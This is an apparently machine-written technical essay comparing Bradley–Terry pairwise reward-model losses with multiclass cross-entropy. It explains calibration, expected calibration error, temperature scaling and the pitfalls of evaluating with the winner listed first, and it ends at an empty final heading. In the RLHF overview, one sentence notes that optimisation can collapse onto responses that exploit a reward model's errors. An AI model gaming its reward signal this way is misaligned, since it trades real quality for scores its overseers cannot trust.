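# Pairwise preference losses and multiclass classification in reward modelling, and what the difference means for confidence

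## How reward models are trained and what calibration means

A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns a single numerical score that estimates how much people would like the response. Developers of large language models use these scores because much of what users want from an answer, such as its tone, is hard to write down as a rule. They train the reward model on examples of human judgement, then use its scores in place of human judges, who could not read every response the language model produces during training.

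Most reward models are used in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Lambert (2026) describes in three steps in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Developers start with a language model that can follow instructions. Next, they collect human preferences and train a reward model on them. Finally, the language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm updates the language model to make high-scoring responses more likely. The algorithm usually also penalizes moving away from the starting model. Zhao (2026) explains in *From Approximation to Emergence* that without this penalty, the search for high scores can collapse onto a narrow set of responses that exploit the reward model's errors.

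Reward models are also used in best-of-N sampling, which involves no further training of the language model. The language model writes N responses to the same prompt, the reward model scores each one, and the user receives the response with the highest score. Only the order of the scores matters in this method, whereas in reinforcement learning their size matters too, because the reward has to outweigh the penalty.

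### Preference pairs and the Bradley–Terry loss

The usual training example is a preference pair, which consists of two responses to one prompt and a label saying which the judge preferred. Comparisons are easier to give than grades. Zhao notes that a rater may have no idea whether a response deserves 7.3 or 8.1 and still be confident about which of two responses is safer or more accurate. The judge may be a paid annotator, an expert, another AI model, or a program that checks answers. Sources of rejected responses include the model in training, an earlier version of it, and human writers. The choice of rejected responses limits what the reward model can learn. If they are all plainly bad, the pairs may teach coarse habits of refusal and formatting but little about subtle truthfulness. If the two responses in a pair are nearly alike, the labels become noisy and expensive.

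Some annotators also record how strong their preference was, for example on a scale from 1 to 5. According to Lambert, the most common practice is to discard this rating and keep only which response was preferred. A slight preference then looks the same in the data as a strong one.

The reward model itself is typically a language model with a small extra layer at the end. The layer reads the network's internal state at the last token (word fragment) of the response and turns it into the score. To train it, developers need a rule that connects scores with choices, and they take the rule from the statistics of paired comparison. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published it in 1952, and statisticians have since applied it to sports teams and consumer products as well as to text. Each item has a positive strength, and item A beats item B with a probability equal to A's share of their combined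 strength. If r_A and r_B are the scores and the strengths are e^(r_A) and e^(r_B), the formula becomes

P(A beats B) = e^(r_A) / (e^(r_A) + e^(r_B)) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(m) = 1 / (1 + e^(−m)).

Here σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Its input is the difference between the two scores, called the margin, and its output is the pair probability. Because the formula uses only this difference, adding the same constant to both scores doesn't change the probability.

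The Bradley–Terry loss for one pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the judge's actual choice:

loss = −log σ(r_preferred − r_rejected).

If the preferred response scores 2.5 and the rejected one scores 1.5, the margin is 1, the pair probability is 1 / (1 + e^(−1)) = 0.73, and the loss is −log 0.73 = 0.31, using natural logarithms. If the judge had chosen the other response, the margin would be −1, the probability of that choice would be 0.27, and the loss would be 1.31. Equal scores give a probability of 0.50 and a loss of 0.69. Training adjusts the network to lower the average loss over all the pairs. Zhao describes this as logistic regression on reward differences. The Elo rating system in chess uses the same formula, and a margin of 1 corresponds to a lead of about 174 rating points.

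### Softmax and cross-entropy in a multiclass classifier

In multiclass classification the labels are fixed in advance and exactly one of them is correct for each input. Take a network that sorts photographs into cats, dogs and rabbits. For each photograph it produces three scores, known as logits, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities that add up to 1:

p_k = e^(z_k) / (e^(z_1) + e^(z_2) + e^(z_3)),

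where z_k is the score for label k. Scores of 2 for cat, 1 for dog and 0 for rabbit give e² = 7.39, e¹ = 2.72 and e⁰ = 1, which sum to 11.11. The probabilities are therefore 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The cross-entropy loss is the negative logarithm of the probability on the correct label. It comes to 0.41 if the photograph shows a cat, 1.41 if it shows a dog and 2.41 if it shows a rabbit.

With only two labels, the softmax reduces to the logistic function of the difference between their scores. The Bradley–Terry loss therefore has the same mathematical form as the loss of a two-label classifier. Most of what researchers know about the confidence of classifiers concerns calibration, and it may not all apply to reward models.

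### Calibration, reliability diagrams and expected calibration error

A classifier's confidence is usually the largest of its softmax probabilities, 0.67 in the example. Calibration is agreement between predicted probabilities and the frequencies with which the predicted events occur. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, illustrate it with 100 predictions, each made with a confidence of 0.8: if the classifier is calibrated, about 80 of them should be right. Their formal definition of perfect calibration requires, for every value p between 0 and 1,

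P(the predicted label is correct | confidence = p) = p.

This condition applies only to the top label. In *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021) also state a stricter condition that covers the whole set of probabilities. Among all photographs given probabilities of 0.67 for cat, 0.24 for dog and 0.09 for rabbit, 67% must show cats, 24% dogs and 9% rabbits. They use the top-label version because it is more practical, and most studies of image classifiers use it too.

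A test set usually has too few predictions with exactly the same confidence to measure accuracy at that confidence, so researchers group predictions with similar confidence into bins. A reliability diagram plots the share of correct predictions in each bin against the bin's average confidence. The points lie on the diagonal for a calibrated classifier and below it for an overconfident one. The expected calibration error (ECE) summarises the diagram in one number. It is the average gap between confidence and share correct across the bins, with each bin weighted by its share of all predictions. The example below calculates the ECE for 100 invented predictions by the animal classifier.

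| Confidence bin | Predictions | Average confidence | Correct | Share correct | Gap | Gap × share of predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 20 | 0.55 | 11 | 0.55 | 0.00 | 0.000 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 30 | 0.75 | 21 | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.015 |
| 0.8 to 1.0 | 50 | 0.95 | 40 | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.075 |

The ECE is 0.015 + 0.075 = 0.09, or 9%. Most of it comes from the top bin, where the classifier is 95% confident but only 80% accurate.

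Minderer and colleagues warn that estimates of ECE can be strongly biased and that many variants exist. They used 100 bins holding equal numbers of predictions, whereas Guo and colleagues used 15 bins of equal width, so figures from different papers are only roughly comparable. A low ECE also does not show that a classifier is useful. On a test set with equal numbers of cats, dogs and rabbits, a classifier that assigns each animal a probability of one third for every photograph is right a third of the time, so its ECE is zero even though it cannot tell the animals apart.

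### Overconfident classifiers and temperature scaling

In principle, cross-entropy should produce calibrated probabilities, since its expected value is lowest exactly when the predicted probabilities equal the true ones. Minderer and colleagues point out that this guarantee holds at the minimum of the loss with unlimited data, and that overfitting or a poorly matched model can break it in practice. Guo and colleagues had earlier found severe miscalibration on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, where a 110-layer network had an ECE of 16.53%, compared with 4.85% for LeNet, a five-layer design from the 1990s. The deeper network was more accurate, but its average confidence was well above its accuracy.

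In their explanation, a large network that already classifies almost every training example correctly can still lower its training loss by raising its confidence, and it continues to do so. In one of their training runs, the error on test images fell from 29% to 27% even though the network was overfitting the cross-entropy loss and its probabilities were getting worse.

As a remedy, they recommended temperature scaling, which leaves the trained network unchanged and divides all its scores by a single number T, the temperature, before the softmax. Developers choose T to minimise the cross-entropy loss on held-out examples. With T = 2, the animal scores of 2, 1 and 0 become 1, 0.5 and 0, and the probabilities soften from 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 to 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19. The order of the labels stays the same, so accuracy does too. Temperature scaling cut the 110-layer network's ECE from 16.53% to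 1.26%, and on the image datasets it generally did better than methods with many more parameters.

Overconfidence is less general than the 2017 results suggested. Minderer and colleagues compared 180 image classifiers and found that several newer designs were both highly accurate and well calibrated. Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, then found that a later generation was underconfident. One of these networks, ConvNeXt, correctly classified 86.2% of test images and had an ECE of 0.094, which temperature scaling reduced to 0.016. But this correction depends on the new data resembling the held-out examples. On the most heavily corrupted images, temperature scaling raised the ECE of another network, EVA, by 0.034. It seems safest to treat overconfidence as a property of particular networks and training methods, and to measure it each time. Cross-entropy alone does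 not determine whether a network will be overconfident or underconfident.

### Two kinds of uncertainty and two uses of the word "calibration"

Epistemic uncertainty comes from limited training data, and a developer can reduce it by collecting more preference pairs. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from variation in the judgements, as when careful judges disagree about two good answers, but collecting more pairs of the same kind will not remove it. A standard reward model does not separate the two. A pair probability near 0.5 may mean that the model has seen few similar pairs, or that judges would split evenly. *RewardUQ* (2026), a framework for comparing reward models that estimate their own uncertainty, puts an upper and a lower bound around each score to account for epistemic uncertainty. It also applies expected calibration error (ECE) to pair probabilities.

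Writers on RLHF also use "calibration" to mean how well a language model's confidence in its own answers matches how often they are correct. The two senses are easy to confuse because both involve a language model and human feedback. The model may state its confidence in words ("I am 90% sure"), or researchers may calculate it from the probabilities of the answer's tokens. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), a tutorial, illustrates calibration with an RLHF-tuned model whose confidence exceeds its accuracy. *Safety-Flag* (2026), a benchmark for language models that moderate content, measured confidence from token probabilities and found every general-purpose model substantially overconfident. The best temperatures ranged from 2.7 to 9.0, and fitting a temperature cut the ECE by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0.

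Such figures describe how often a language model's own decisions are right, so they don't directly measure whether a reward model's pair probabilities match judges' choices. A reward model could predict those choices accurately and still train a language model to sound overconfident, for instance if the judges preferred confident answers.

### The event behind the probability

For the animal classifier, a confidence of 0.67 is the estimated probability that the photograph shows a cat. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026) observes that the standard calibration methods all assume each example has one correct label, and measure confidence against whether the prediction matches that label. Outcome reward models fit this assumption. Lambert describes them as learning from responses marked correct or incorrect and predicting the probability that an answer is correct. A reward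 model trained on preference pairs has no such label to learn from. Lambert nevertheless introduces the output of an RLHF reward model as the probability that an input is "of high quality", and explains in parentheses that this means being the chosen answer of a pair.

A response can be likely to win a comparison without being good. Suppose three responses to one prompt score 0, 3 and 6. The Bradley–Terry formula gives the middle response a 95% chance of beating the first and a 5% chance of beating the third, though its score is 3 in both comparisons. All three may be poor answers, or all three excellent, so Zhao advises against reading the raw score as an absolute utility. The pair probability can still be checked for calibration, but it is the probability that one response is preferred to another, and reading it as the chance that a response is correct requires further argument.

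## What each loss function treats as the outcome

A multiclass classifier learns to predict a label from a single input. A photograph of a cat keeps its label whatever other photographs are in the collection. A preference label belongs to a pair of responses, so response A can be preferred to response B and still lose its next comparison. Zhao draws a similar contrast with supervised fine-tuning, in which a language model learns to imitate example answers as targets. A comparison ranks two candidates without identifying either as the one right response.

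The rest of this section uses one invented example. A language model writes three responses to the same prompt, and judges compare each pair 15 times.

| Pair | Result | Share won by the first response |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 10–5 | 0.667 |
| B against C | 10–5 | 0.667 |
| A against C | 12–3 | 0.800 |

The Bradley–Terry formula fits these results exactly if A, B and C have strengths of 4, 2 and 1. A then beats B with probability 4/(4 + 2) = 0.667, B beats C with probability 2/(2 + 1) = 0.667, and A beats C with probability 4/(4 + 1) = 0.8. The natural logarithms of the strengths give scores of 1.39, 0.69 and 0.

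B wins 15 of its comparisons and loses 15. These results don't contradict each other, because B is weaker than A and stronger than C. By contrast, if half the labels on a photograph were "cat" and half were "not a cat", a developer would suspect that many of them were mistakes.

### The Bradley–Terry loss as a two-class problem

A comparison becomes a classification problem if the input is an ordered pair of responses and the label says which position holds the preferred one. Let y = 1 if the judge picks the first response and y = 0 if the judge picks the second, and let m = r_first − r_second. The two-class cross-entropy loss is

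loss = −[y log σ(m) + (1 − y) log(1 − σ(m))].

Because 1 − σ(m) = σ(−m), this equals −log σ(r_first − r_second) when the judge picks the first response and −log σ(r_second − r_first) when the judge picks the second. Both are the Bradley–Terry loss, since each subtracts the rejected response's score from the preferred response's score. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, write this loss using a softmax over the two scores and a label of (1, 0) or (0, 1).

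In a pairwise preference loss, the two classes are only the positions of the responses. Swapping the responses swaps the label, reverses the sign of the margin and turns a pair probability p into 1 − p, a property called antisymmetry. A classifier of cats and dogs has no such symmetry, and it can learn that cats are more common by adding a constant to the cat score. The Bradley–Terry formula doesn't include a constant like this, and equal scores always give 0.5, so the model cannot represent a judge's habit of choosing whichever response comes first.

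Antisymmetry follows from how the model computes its scores. A classifier calculates a cat score and a dog score from one photograph, using different output weights. A reward model runs the same network, with the same output weights, once on each response. Sun and colleagues also consider a network that takes both responses together and predicts the winner. Its prediction might change when the order of the responses changes, and it would not give the score for a single response that reinforcement learning normally needs.

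### How each loss moves the scores

The derivative of σ(m) is σ(m)(1 − σ(m)), so the derivative of −log σ(m) is −(1 − σ(m)). The margin rises one for one with the preferred response's score and falls one for one with the rejected response's score. The gradients are therefore

∂loss/∂r_preferred = −(1 − σ(m)) and ∂loss/∂r_rejected = 1 − σ(m).

At the level of the scores, gradient descent pushes the preferred response up and the rejected response down by equal amounts, in proportion to the probability the model gave to the outcome that did not happen. With the strengths above, another win for A over C would produce a push of 0.2 on each score, and a win for C would produce a push of 0.8. Pairs the model already predicts correctly with high confidence have almost no effect, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* describes as an implicit way of concentrating on hard examples.

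In a multiclass classifier, the gradient on the correct label's score is p − 1, where p is that label's probability, and the gradient on every other score is that label's probability. If the classifier gives a photograph of a cat probabilities of 0.67 for cat, 0.24 for dog and 0.09 for rabbit, the gradients are −0.33, 0.24 and 0.09. Each time the photograph is used in training, the loss pushes its cat score up and the other two down. The Bradley–Terry loss, by contrast, pushes B's score up in 15 comparisons and down in the other 15.

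Adding up the gradients over all of a response's comparisons gives its expected wins minus its observed wins. If all three scores start equal, each response has 15 expected wins in its 30 comparisons. Training then raises the score of A, which won 22, lowers the score of C, which won 8, and leaves the score of B, which won 15, unchanged. The scores stop moving when expected and observed wins agree for every response. For A, the fitted strengths give 15 × 0.667 + 15 × 0.8 = 22 expected wins.

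Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, call this condition the retrodictive criterion. They also show that, among all sets of pair probabilities that satisfy it, the Bradley–Terry probabilities have the highest entropy, which means roughly that they add the fewest further assumptions. The condition is a weak form of calibration because it applies only to the training comparisons and only to each response's total, so errors against individual opponents can cancel out. A neural reward model may not meet it exactly even on those comparisons, since the network cannot adjust each response's score independently.

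### A classifier trained on winners and losers

A developer could also break up the pairs, label each response 1 if it won its comparison and 0 if it lost, and train an ordinary two-class classifier on single responses. Sun and colleagues propose this classifier as an alternative to the Bradley–Terry loss and test it in experiments. In the example, B appears 30 times in the training data, 15 times with each label. The labels differ because of the responses B was compared with, which are no longer part of the input.

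Under cross-entropy, the best prediction for each response is its observed overall win rate, which is 22/30 = 0.733 for A, 0.5 for B and 8/30 = 0.267 for C. In the notation of Sun and colleagues, the classifier learns P(i wins), the probability that response i beats an opponent drawn at random from those it meets, whereas Bradley–Terry learns P(i beats j) for a particular opponent j.

The win rates rank the three responses correctly. To use the classifier as a reward model, a developer would take its logits as scores. The logit of a probability p is log(p/(1 − p)), which gives 1.01 for A, 0 for B and −1.01 for C. Treating the differences between these logits as Bradley–Terry margins gives the following pair probabilities.

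| Pair | Judges' choices | Bradley–Terry | Win/lose classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.733 |
| B over C | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.733 |
| A over C | 0.800 | 0.800 | 0.883 |

The classifier fits its labels as well as it can, but every pair probability is too high. A was compared only with weaker responses and C only with stronger ones, which exaggerates the distance between them.

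With a different mix of opponents, the error can go the other way. Suppose each response met equal numbers of opponents with strengths of 4, 2 and 1. A's expected win rate would be the average of 0.5, 0.667 and 0.8, or 0.656, and C's would be 0.344. The logit differences would then give 0.656 for A over B and 0.784 for A over C, slightly below the correct values of 0.667 and 0.8. When all responses face the same mix of opponents, the difference between two logits cannot be larger than the corresponding Bradley–Terry margin.

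Sun and colleagues make the same assumption about opponents when they prove a link between the two kinds of score. For data that follow the Bradley–Terry formula, they show that the logit of a response's win rate is at least its Bradley–Terry score minus a constant that is the same for every response. This lower bound does not determine the differences between scores, so it is not enough to convert the classifier's output into pair probabilities.

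The classifier can also rank responses in the wrong order when their opponents differ in strength. Suppose a fourth response, D, has a strength of 0.25 and meets only C, 300 times. C should win 240 of these comparisons, giving it 248 wins out of 330, or 75%. A's win rate is still 73%, so the classifier now ranks C above A, even though A beat C 12–3. The Bradley–Terry strengths of A, B and C stay at 4, 2 and 1 because the formula adjusts for D's weakness.

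Real preference data rarely include 30 comparisons of one response. Sun and colleagues contrast reward modelling, where a response typically appears in one comparison, with a public leaderboard that ranked 130 language models using more than 1.7 million comparisons, an average of over 26,000 per model. In reward modelling, a network therefore has to generalise from similar responses, and the conflicting labels are spread across them. A mediocre answer gets the label 1 if the alternative was bad and 0 if the alternative was good. How much this matters depends on how the developer chose the pairs.

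### Why a single score is not a probability

Adding the same constant to both scores in a pair leaves the pair probability unchanged, and this offset may differ from prompt to prompt. If r(x, y) is the score of response y to prompt x and c(x) is the offset for that prompt, the new margin between responses y₁ and y₂ is

[r(x, y₁) + c(x)] − [r(x, y₂) + c(x)] = r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂).

The offset cancels out, so every pair probability and every loss value stays the same. Zhao states this as a proposition. A developer cannot determine c(x) from the labels, however many same-prompt comparisons they collect.

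The same thing happens when Bradley–Terry is written as a logistic regression, as in *Ludometrics* (2018), a paper on measuring luck in games. Each comparison has an entry of 1 for one player, −1 for the other and 0 for everyone else, so with three players, a comparison of A with B becomes (1, −1, 0). Every such row adds up to zero, so n players have only n − 1 independent scores, and the model needs an extra condition to fix the remaining one. *Ludometrics* requires the scores to add up to zero, which turns 1.39, 0.69 and 0 into 0.69, 0 and −0.69. This changes B's score from 0.69 to 0 but leaves its chances of beating A or C the same.

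A single reward score cannot be read as a probability. Adding the same constant to every score for a prompt leaves the predicted choices unchanged, but it would change the result of any rule for converting one score into a probability. For the same reason, the loss provides no basis for a fixed threshold, such as accepting any response that scores above 3. Two responses to one prompt might score 5 and 4, while two responses to another score −2 and −3. Both margins are 1, so both pair probabilities are 0.73, and subtracting 7 from the first prompt's scores would make the two sets identical. A trained network will produce a particular offset for each prompt, which may be useful, but a developer would have to test that separately.

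Comparisons between responses to different prompts would remove some of this freedom, because c(x₁) and c(x₂) would no longer cancel. Only one constant, shared by all prompts, would remain undetermined. Sun and colleagues argue that the theory does not restrict comparisons to a single prompt, although developers usually collect them that way.

Like a reward model's scores, a multiclass classifier's logits can all be shifted by the same constant without changing the probabilities. Adding 10 to the scores for cat, dog and rabbit leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged, so a cat score of 2 is not a probability either. But the classifier also has a complete list of labels, so the softmax can turn the scores into a probability for each one. A reward model has no complete list of possible responses. Its scores for two responses can be used to calculate the probability that one is preferred to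 the other. A developer can also apply a softmax to the scores for several responses, but the resulting probabilities depend on which responses are in the set.

The win/lose classifier is the exception because its labels determine the offset of its logits. Adding 1 to all of them would raise A's predicted win rate from 0.733 to 0.882 and make the fit worse. A logit of 0 means that a response wins half of its comparisons. The classifier doesn't take a second response as input, but the probability it outputs is still a win rate against the opponents in the training data.

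### What sets the size of a margin

Multiplying all the scores by a positive number, as temperature scaling does, keeps the responses in the same order but changes the pair probabilities, so the training labels can determine the multiplier. The table shows the effect of halving or doubling the fitted scores in the example.

| Scores | A over B | A over C | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halved | 0.586 | 0.667 | 0.615 |
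| As fitted | 0.667 | 0.800 | 0.591 |
| Doubled | 0.800 | 0.941 | 0.662 |

Best-of-N sampling would select A in all three cases. The loss is lowest in the middle row, where the probabilities match the judges' choices. Halving the scores makes the model underconfident and doubling them makes it overconfident.

The data show in this way how noisy the judgements are. Sun and colleagues model noisy judges by setting the probability of choosing the better of two responses to σ(β × the difference in true utility). Utility is how good a response really is on the scale the judges share, and β measures how reliably they detect a difference. If β is 0 they choose at random, and as β grows they come closer to always picking the better response. A reward model trained on their choices can learn only the product of β and the utility difference, so its margins combine the two.

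Suppose the judges in the example have β = 1. Judges with the same utilities but β = 2 would prefer A to B in 80% of comparisons instead of 67%, and the fitted margin would double from 0.69 to 1.39, even though the difference in quality between the responses would be the same. A margin of 0.69 means that judges choose one response over the other by two to one, which could reflect a large difference in quality that careless judges often miss or a small one that careful judges usually catch. Margins from two reward models may therefore not be comparable if different groups of annotators labelled their data.

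The labels determine the size of a margin much less precisely when one response nearly always wins. Changing a pair probability from 0.50 to 0.51 changes the margin by 0.04, whereas changing it from 0.98 to 0.99 changes the margin by 0.70. Sun and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions on the network and the true rewards, a reward model's pair probabilities and margins approach the true ones as the number of comparisons grows. But their bound on the margin error gets worse as the probability approaches 0 or 1, and they recommend comparing responses that are fairly close in reward. If judges always prefer one response, no finite margin minimises the loss, and the margin can keep growing during training.

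### The assumptions behind the formula

Sun and colleagues list the assumptions a developer makes when applying the Bradley–Terry formula to human judgements. Each response has one fixed utility for its prompt. Each judge adds a personal bias to the utility of each response and chooses the response with the higher total. The difference between the two biases follows a logistic distribution, whose cumulative distribution function is σ. A judge prefers A to B unless the biases favour B by more than the difference in utility, r_A − r_B, so the probability that the judge prefers A is σ(r_A − r_B).

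Sun and colleagues point out that the model is the same whether the judges' scores are random or the scores are fixed and the comparison itself is random. In the example, A's 10–5 record against B could come from ten judges who always prefer A and five who always prefer B, or from fifteen judges who would each choose A two times out of three. The pair probability is 0.667 in both cases, although the judges disagree with each other in the first and each judge is inconsistent in the second.

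The psychologist Louis Thurstone had proposed a similar model in 1927 with Gaussian instead of logistic noise, which replaces σ with Φ, the normal cumulative distribution function. Hamilton and colleagues report an argument from the 1960s that links each model to a different account of how a judge forms an impression of an item. If the impression is the average of many small reactions, the noise is approximately Gaussian and Thurstone's model follows. If the strongest reaction sets the impression, the noise typically follows a Gumbel distribution, and the difference between two Gumbel variables with the same spread is logistic.

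The choice between the Thurstone and Bradley–Terry models matters little for moderate probabilities, and Hamilton and colleagues say that the fitted models are usually very similar. If both models give 0.667 for A over B and for B over C, Thurstone's model predicts 0.806 for A over C and Bradley–Terry predicts 0.800, a difference of less than a tenth of a win over 15 comparisons. The models diverge when one response is much better than the other. If the gap between two responses is eight times the gap between A and B, Bradley–Terry gives the weaker response one chance in 257 of winning, and Thurstone's model gives it about one in 3,500. A very high pair probability therefore depends partly on the assumed shape of the noise, and only a large number of comparisons between very unequal responses could show which shape is right.

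Bradley–Terry also assumes a strict form of transitivity, in which the odds multiply. In the invented results, the odds of A beating B and of B beating C are both 2 to 1, so the odds of A beating C have to be 4 to 1, which is exactly what the results show. If A had beaten C only 8–7, no three strengths could have matched all the results.

Softmax classification can represent any division of probability among three labels for a single photograph, as long as no label has a probability of exactly zero. Three responses also have three scores, but only two are independent, and they must determine three pair probabilities, so those probabilities can't all vary independently. With ten responses, nine independent scores must determine 45 pair probabilities.

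The model still produces an answer when the assumption fails. Hamilton and colleagues explain that, for a given schedule of comparisons, the Bradley–Terry fit depends only on each item's total number of wins. Suppose B had beaten A 8–7, C had beaten B 8–7, and A had beaten C 15–0. These preferences are circular, but A still has 22 wins, B has 15 and C has 8, so the fitted strengths are again 4, 2 and 1. The model gives A a 67% chance of beating B, although B won more of their comparisons, and an 80% chance of beating C, which A beat every time. Expected and observed total wins match for all three responses, so the error appears only when the probabilities are checked pair by pair.

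## Defining and measuring confidence on a single pair

A reward model predicts that the response with the higher score will win the comparison. Its confidence in that prediction is the larger of the pair probability p and 1 − p. If the model gives A a 30% chance of beating B, it predicts a win for B with a confidence of 0.7. In terms of the margin m,

confidence = max(p, 1 − p) = σ(|m|),

because the sign of the margin determines only which response the model favours. Confidence is 0.5 when the scores are equal and approaches 1 as they move apart. Margins of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 give confidences of 0.62, 0.73, 0.88 and 0.98. The confidence of the animal classifier could fall as low as one third, since it had three labels to choose from. If a reward model is calibrated, judges choose its favoured response in 70% of the pairs on which its confidence is 0.7.

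*RewardUQ* also uses "confident" in another sense. It puts upper and lower bounds around each response's score and counts a prediction as confident if the two intervals don't overlap. If the scores are 0.4 and 0, each ±0.1, the pair probability is only 0.60, but the intervals are separate, so the prediction is confident in this sense. If the scores are 3 and 0, each ±2, the pair probability is 0.95, but the intervals overlap, so the prediction is not confident in this sense. From here on, confidence means max(p, 1 − p).

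### Antisymmetry and the missing positive class

In most two-class problems, one class is called positive. A screening test might detect 95% of patients who have a disease (its true-positive rate) but clear only 80% of those who don't (its true-negative rate), so its developer needs to report both figures. For a preference pair, "positive" could only mean that the first response won, and which response comes first is arbitrary.

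Suppose a reward model predicts the winner in 80 out of 100 pairs, and a developer enters each pair in both orders. The winner comes first in 100 entries and second in the other 100, and the model predicts 80 correctly in each group. The true-positive and true-negative rates are both 80%, the same as the accuracy. RewardUQ derives this equality from antisymmetry and concludes that accuracy alone describes how often the predictions are right.

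Antisymmetry also fixes the decision threshold at 0.5, because only that threshold gives the same winner whichever response comes first. Suppose a reward model gives A a 55% chance of beating B, and the developer's rule picks the first response only if its probability of winning is above 0.6. The rule would pick B if A came first, and A if B came first. A screening test doesn't have this constraint, so its developer can flag every patient with a probability of disease above 0.3 in order to miss fewer cases. The developer of a reward model can still set a minimum confidence and send less certain pairs to a human judge.

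A reliability diagram of pair probabilities looks the same after a half-turn about the point (0.5, 0.5). If the first response won 60% of the entries in which the model gave it a probability of 0.7, reversing those entries produces a point with a prediction of 0.3 and a win share of 0.4. Like an overconfident classifier, an overconfident reward model has points below the diagonal on the right, but it also has points above the diagonal on the left. RewardUQ describes the resulting line as too flat, and the line for an underconfident model as S-shaped.

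The same symmetry applies to RewardUQ's bounds. If the bounds on A's chance of beating B are 0.62 and 0.82, the bounds on B's chance of beating A are 0.18 and 0.38. RewardUQ measures how far the lower bounds lie above the observed frequencies and how far the upper bounds lie below them. Each upper bound is 1 minus the lower bound for the reversed pair, so the two errors are identical and RewardUQ reports only one.

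### The winner-first error

Preference datasets often store the preferred response first and the rejected one second. This does no harm in training, because computing the Bradley–Terry loss requires knowing which response won. But if a developer computes the ECE of the probability that the first response wins, the label is 1 for every pair.

Suppose that in every pair, judges prefer one response, the favourite, with probability 0.7. The model correctly assigns 0.7 to the favourite and 0.3 to the other response. On average, the favourite wins 70 out of 100 pairs.

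| Data | Prediction for first response | Entries | First response won | Gap | Gap × share of entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winner first | 0.7 | 70 | 100% | 0.3 | 0.21 |
| Winner first | 0.3 | 30 | 100% | 0.7 | 0.21 |
| Both orders | 0.7 | 100 | 70% | 0 | 0 |
| Both orders | 0.3 | 100 | 30% | 0 | 0 |

The ECE is 0.42 on the winner-first data, even though every probability is correct. It is 0 when each pair appears in both orders. Swapping the responses at random in half of the pairs also gives 0, apart from chance variation.

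*Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (Shen, Sharma and Qin, 2024), a comparison of four public preference datasets, describes a variant of this mistake. The developer uses the winner's probability as the confidence and counts the model as right whenever that probability is above 0.5. Every bin above 0.5 then has 100% accuracy, and every bin below it has 0%. The ECE in the example would be 0.30, and it could reach zero only if every probability were 0 or 1.

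Both versions of the mistake favour overconfident models. If the model in the example gave every favourite a probability of 0.9 instead of 0.7, its winner-first ECE would fall from 0.42 to 0.34. A developer who chose a temperature by this measure would make the model more and more overconfident.

One fix is to use max(p, 1 − p) as the confidence and count how often the favoured response won. The only earlier study of reward-model calibration that Shen and colleagues found used this method. They propose entering each pair twice instead, with a label of 1 when the winner comes first and 0 when it comes second, so the diagram covers the whole range from 0 to 1. RewardUQ doubles its evaluation data this way for all its calibration measures.

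Shen and colleagues say that the two methods give the same ECE, which is true if a bin boundary lies at 0.5. With 15 equal-width bins, the number Guo and colleagues used, the middle bin runs from 0.467 to 0.533 and contains both copies of every pair that falls in it. The bin's average prediction and share of wins are therefore both 0.5 whatever the judges chose, which hides any error on the least confident pairs. Using an even number of equal-width bins avoids this problem.

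Doubling the data adds no new judgements. The left half of the diagram repeats the right half, so a developer should calculate margins of error from the number of pairs rather than the number of entries. Random swapping puts different pairs in each half but leaves about half as many pairs in each bin, so chance produces larger gaps.

The storage order still affects published results. Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, trained reward models for simulated robots and published reliability diagrams that cover only half the probability range. They explain that their dataset always lists the preferred item second, so the label is always 1. Half a diagram is enough if the axis shows max(p, 1 − p), because the other half is its mirror image. If the axis shows the winner's probability, the diagram contains the error described above,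 so a reader needs to know which quantity the axis shows.

### Why ECE needs a second measure

Like the classifier that assigned one third to every animal, a reward model that gives every pair a probability of 0.5 has an ECE of zero on swapped data. In experiments by Shen and colleagues, ECE fell when they added wrong labels to the training data. Developers therefore need a second measure that also depends on how well the model tells good responses from bad ones.

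Two common choices are the log loss, which is the average Bradley–Terry loss on the test pairs, and the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the label. Neither depends on the order in which the dataset stores a pair. Reversing the pair turns p into 1 − p and the label z into 1 − z, so (z − p)² stays the same. Developers can therefore compute both measures directly on winner-first data. The table compares four models on the example above, in which the favourite wins 70% of the time.

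| Probability given to the favourite | ECE, winner first | ECE, both orders | Log loss | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.693 | 0.250 |
| 0.70 | 0.42 | 0.00 | 0.611 | 0.210 |
| 0.90 | 0.34 | 0.20 | 0.765 | 0.250 |
| 0.99 | 0.30 | 0.29 | 1.389 | 0.294 |

The log loss and the Brier score are both lowest for the model with the correct probabilities, but the winner-first ECE is lowest for the most overconfident one. The Brier score alone doesn't show what is wrong with a model, since it is 0.25 both for the model that always answers 0.5 and for the one that answers 0.9. For the second model, 0.04 of the score is its calibration gap of 0.2, squared, and the remaining 0.21 comes from the judges' disagreement, which no model could remove. The first model has no calibration gap, but it never identifies the favourite.

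Zhou and Biyik report both ECE and the Brier score. On a simulated walking task, their own method had the lowest ECE, but an ensemble of separately trained models had the lowest Brier score. The log loss and the Brier score are hard to compare between datasets, because the lowest achievable value depends on how often the judges agree. A perfect model would have a Brier score of 0.21 if favourites won 70% of the time and 0.09 if they won 90% of the time.

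### Recalibrating without an intercept

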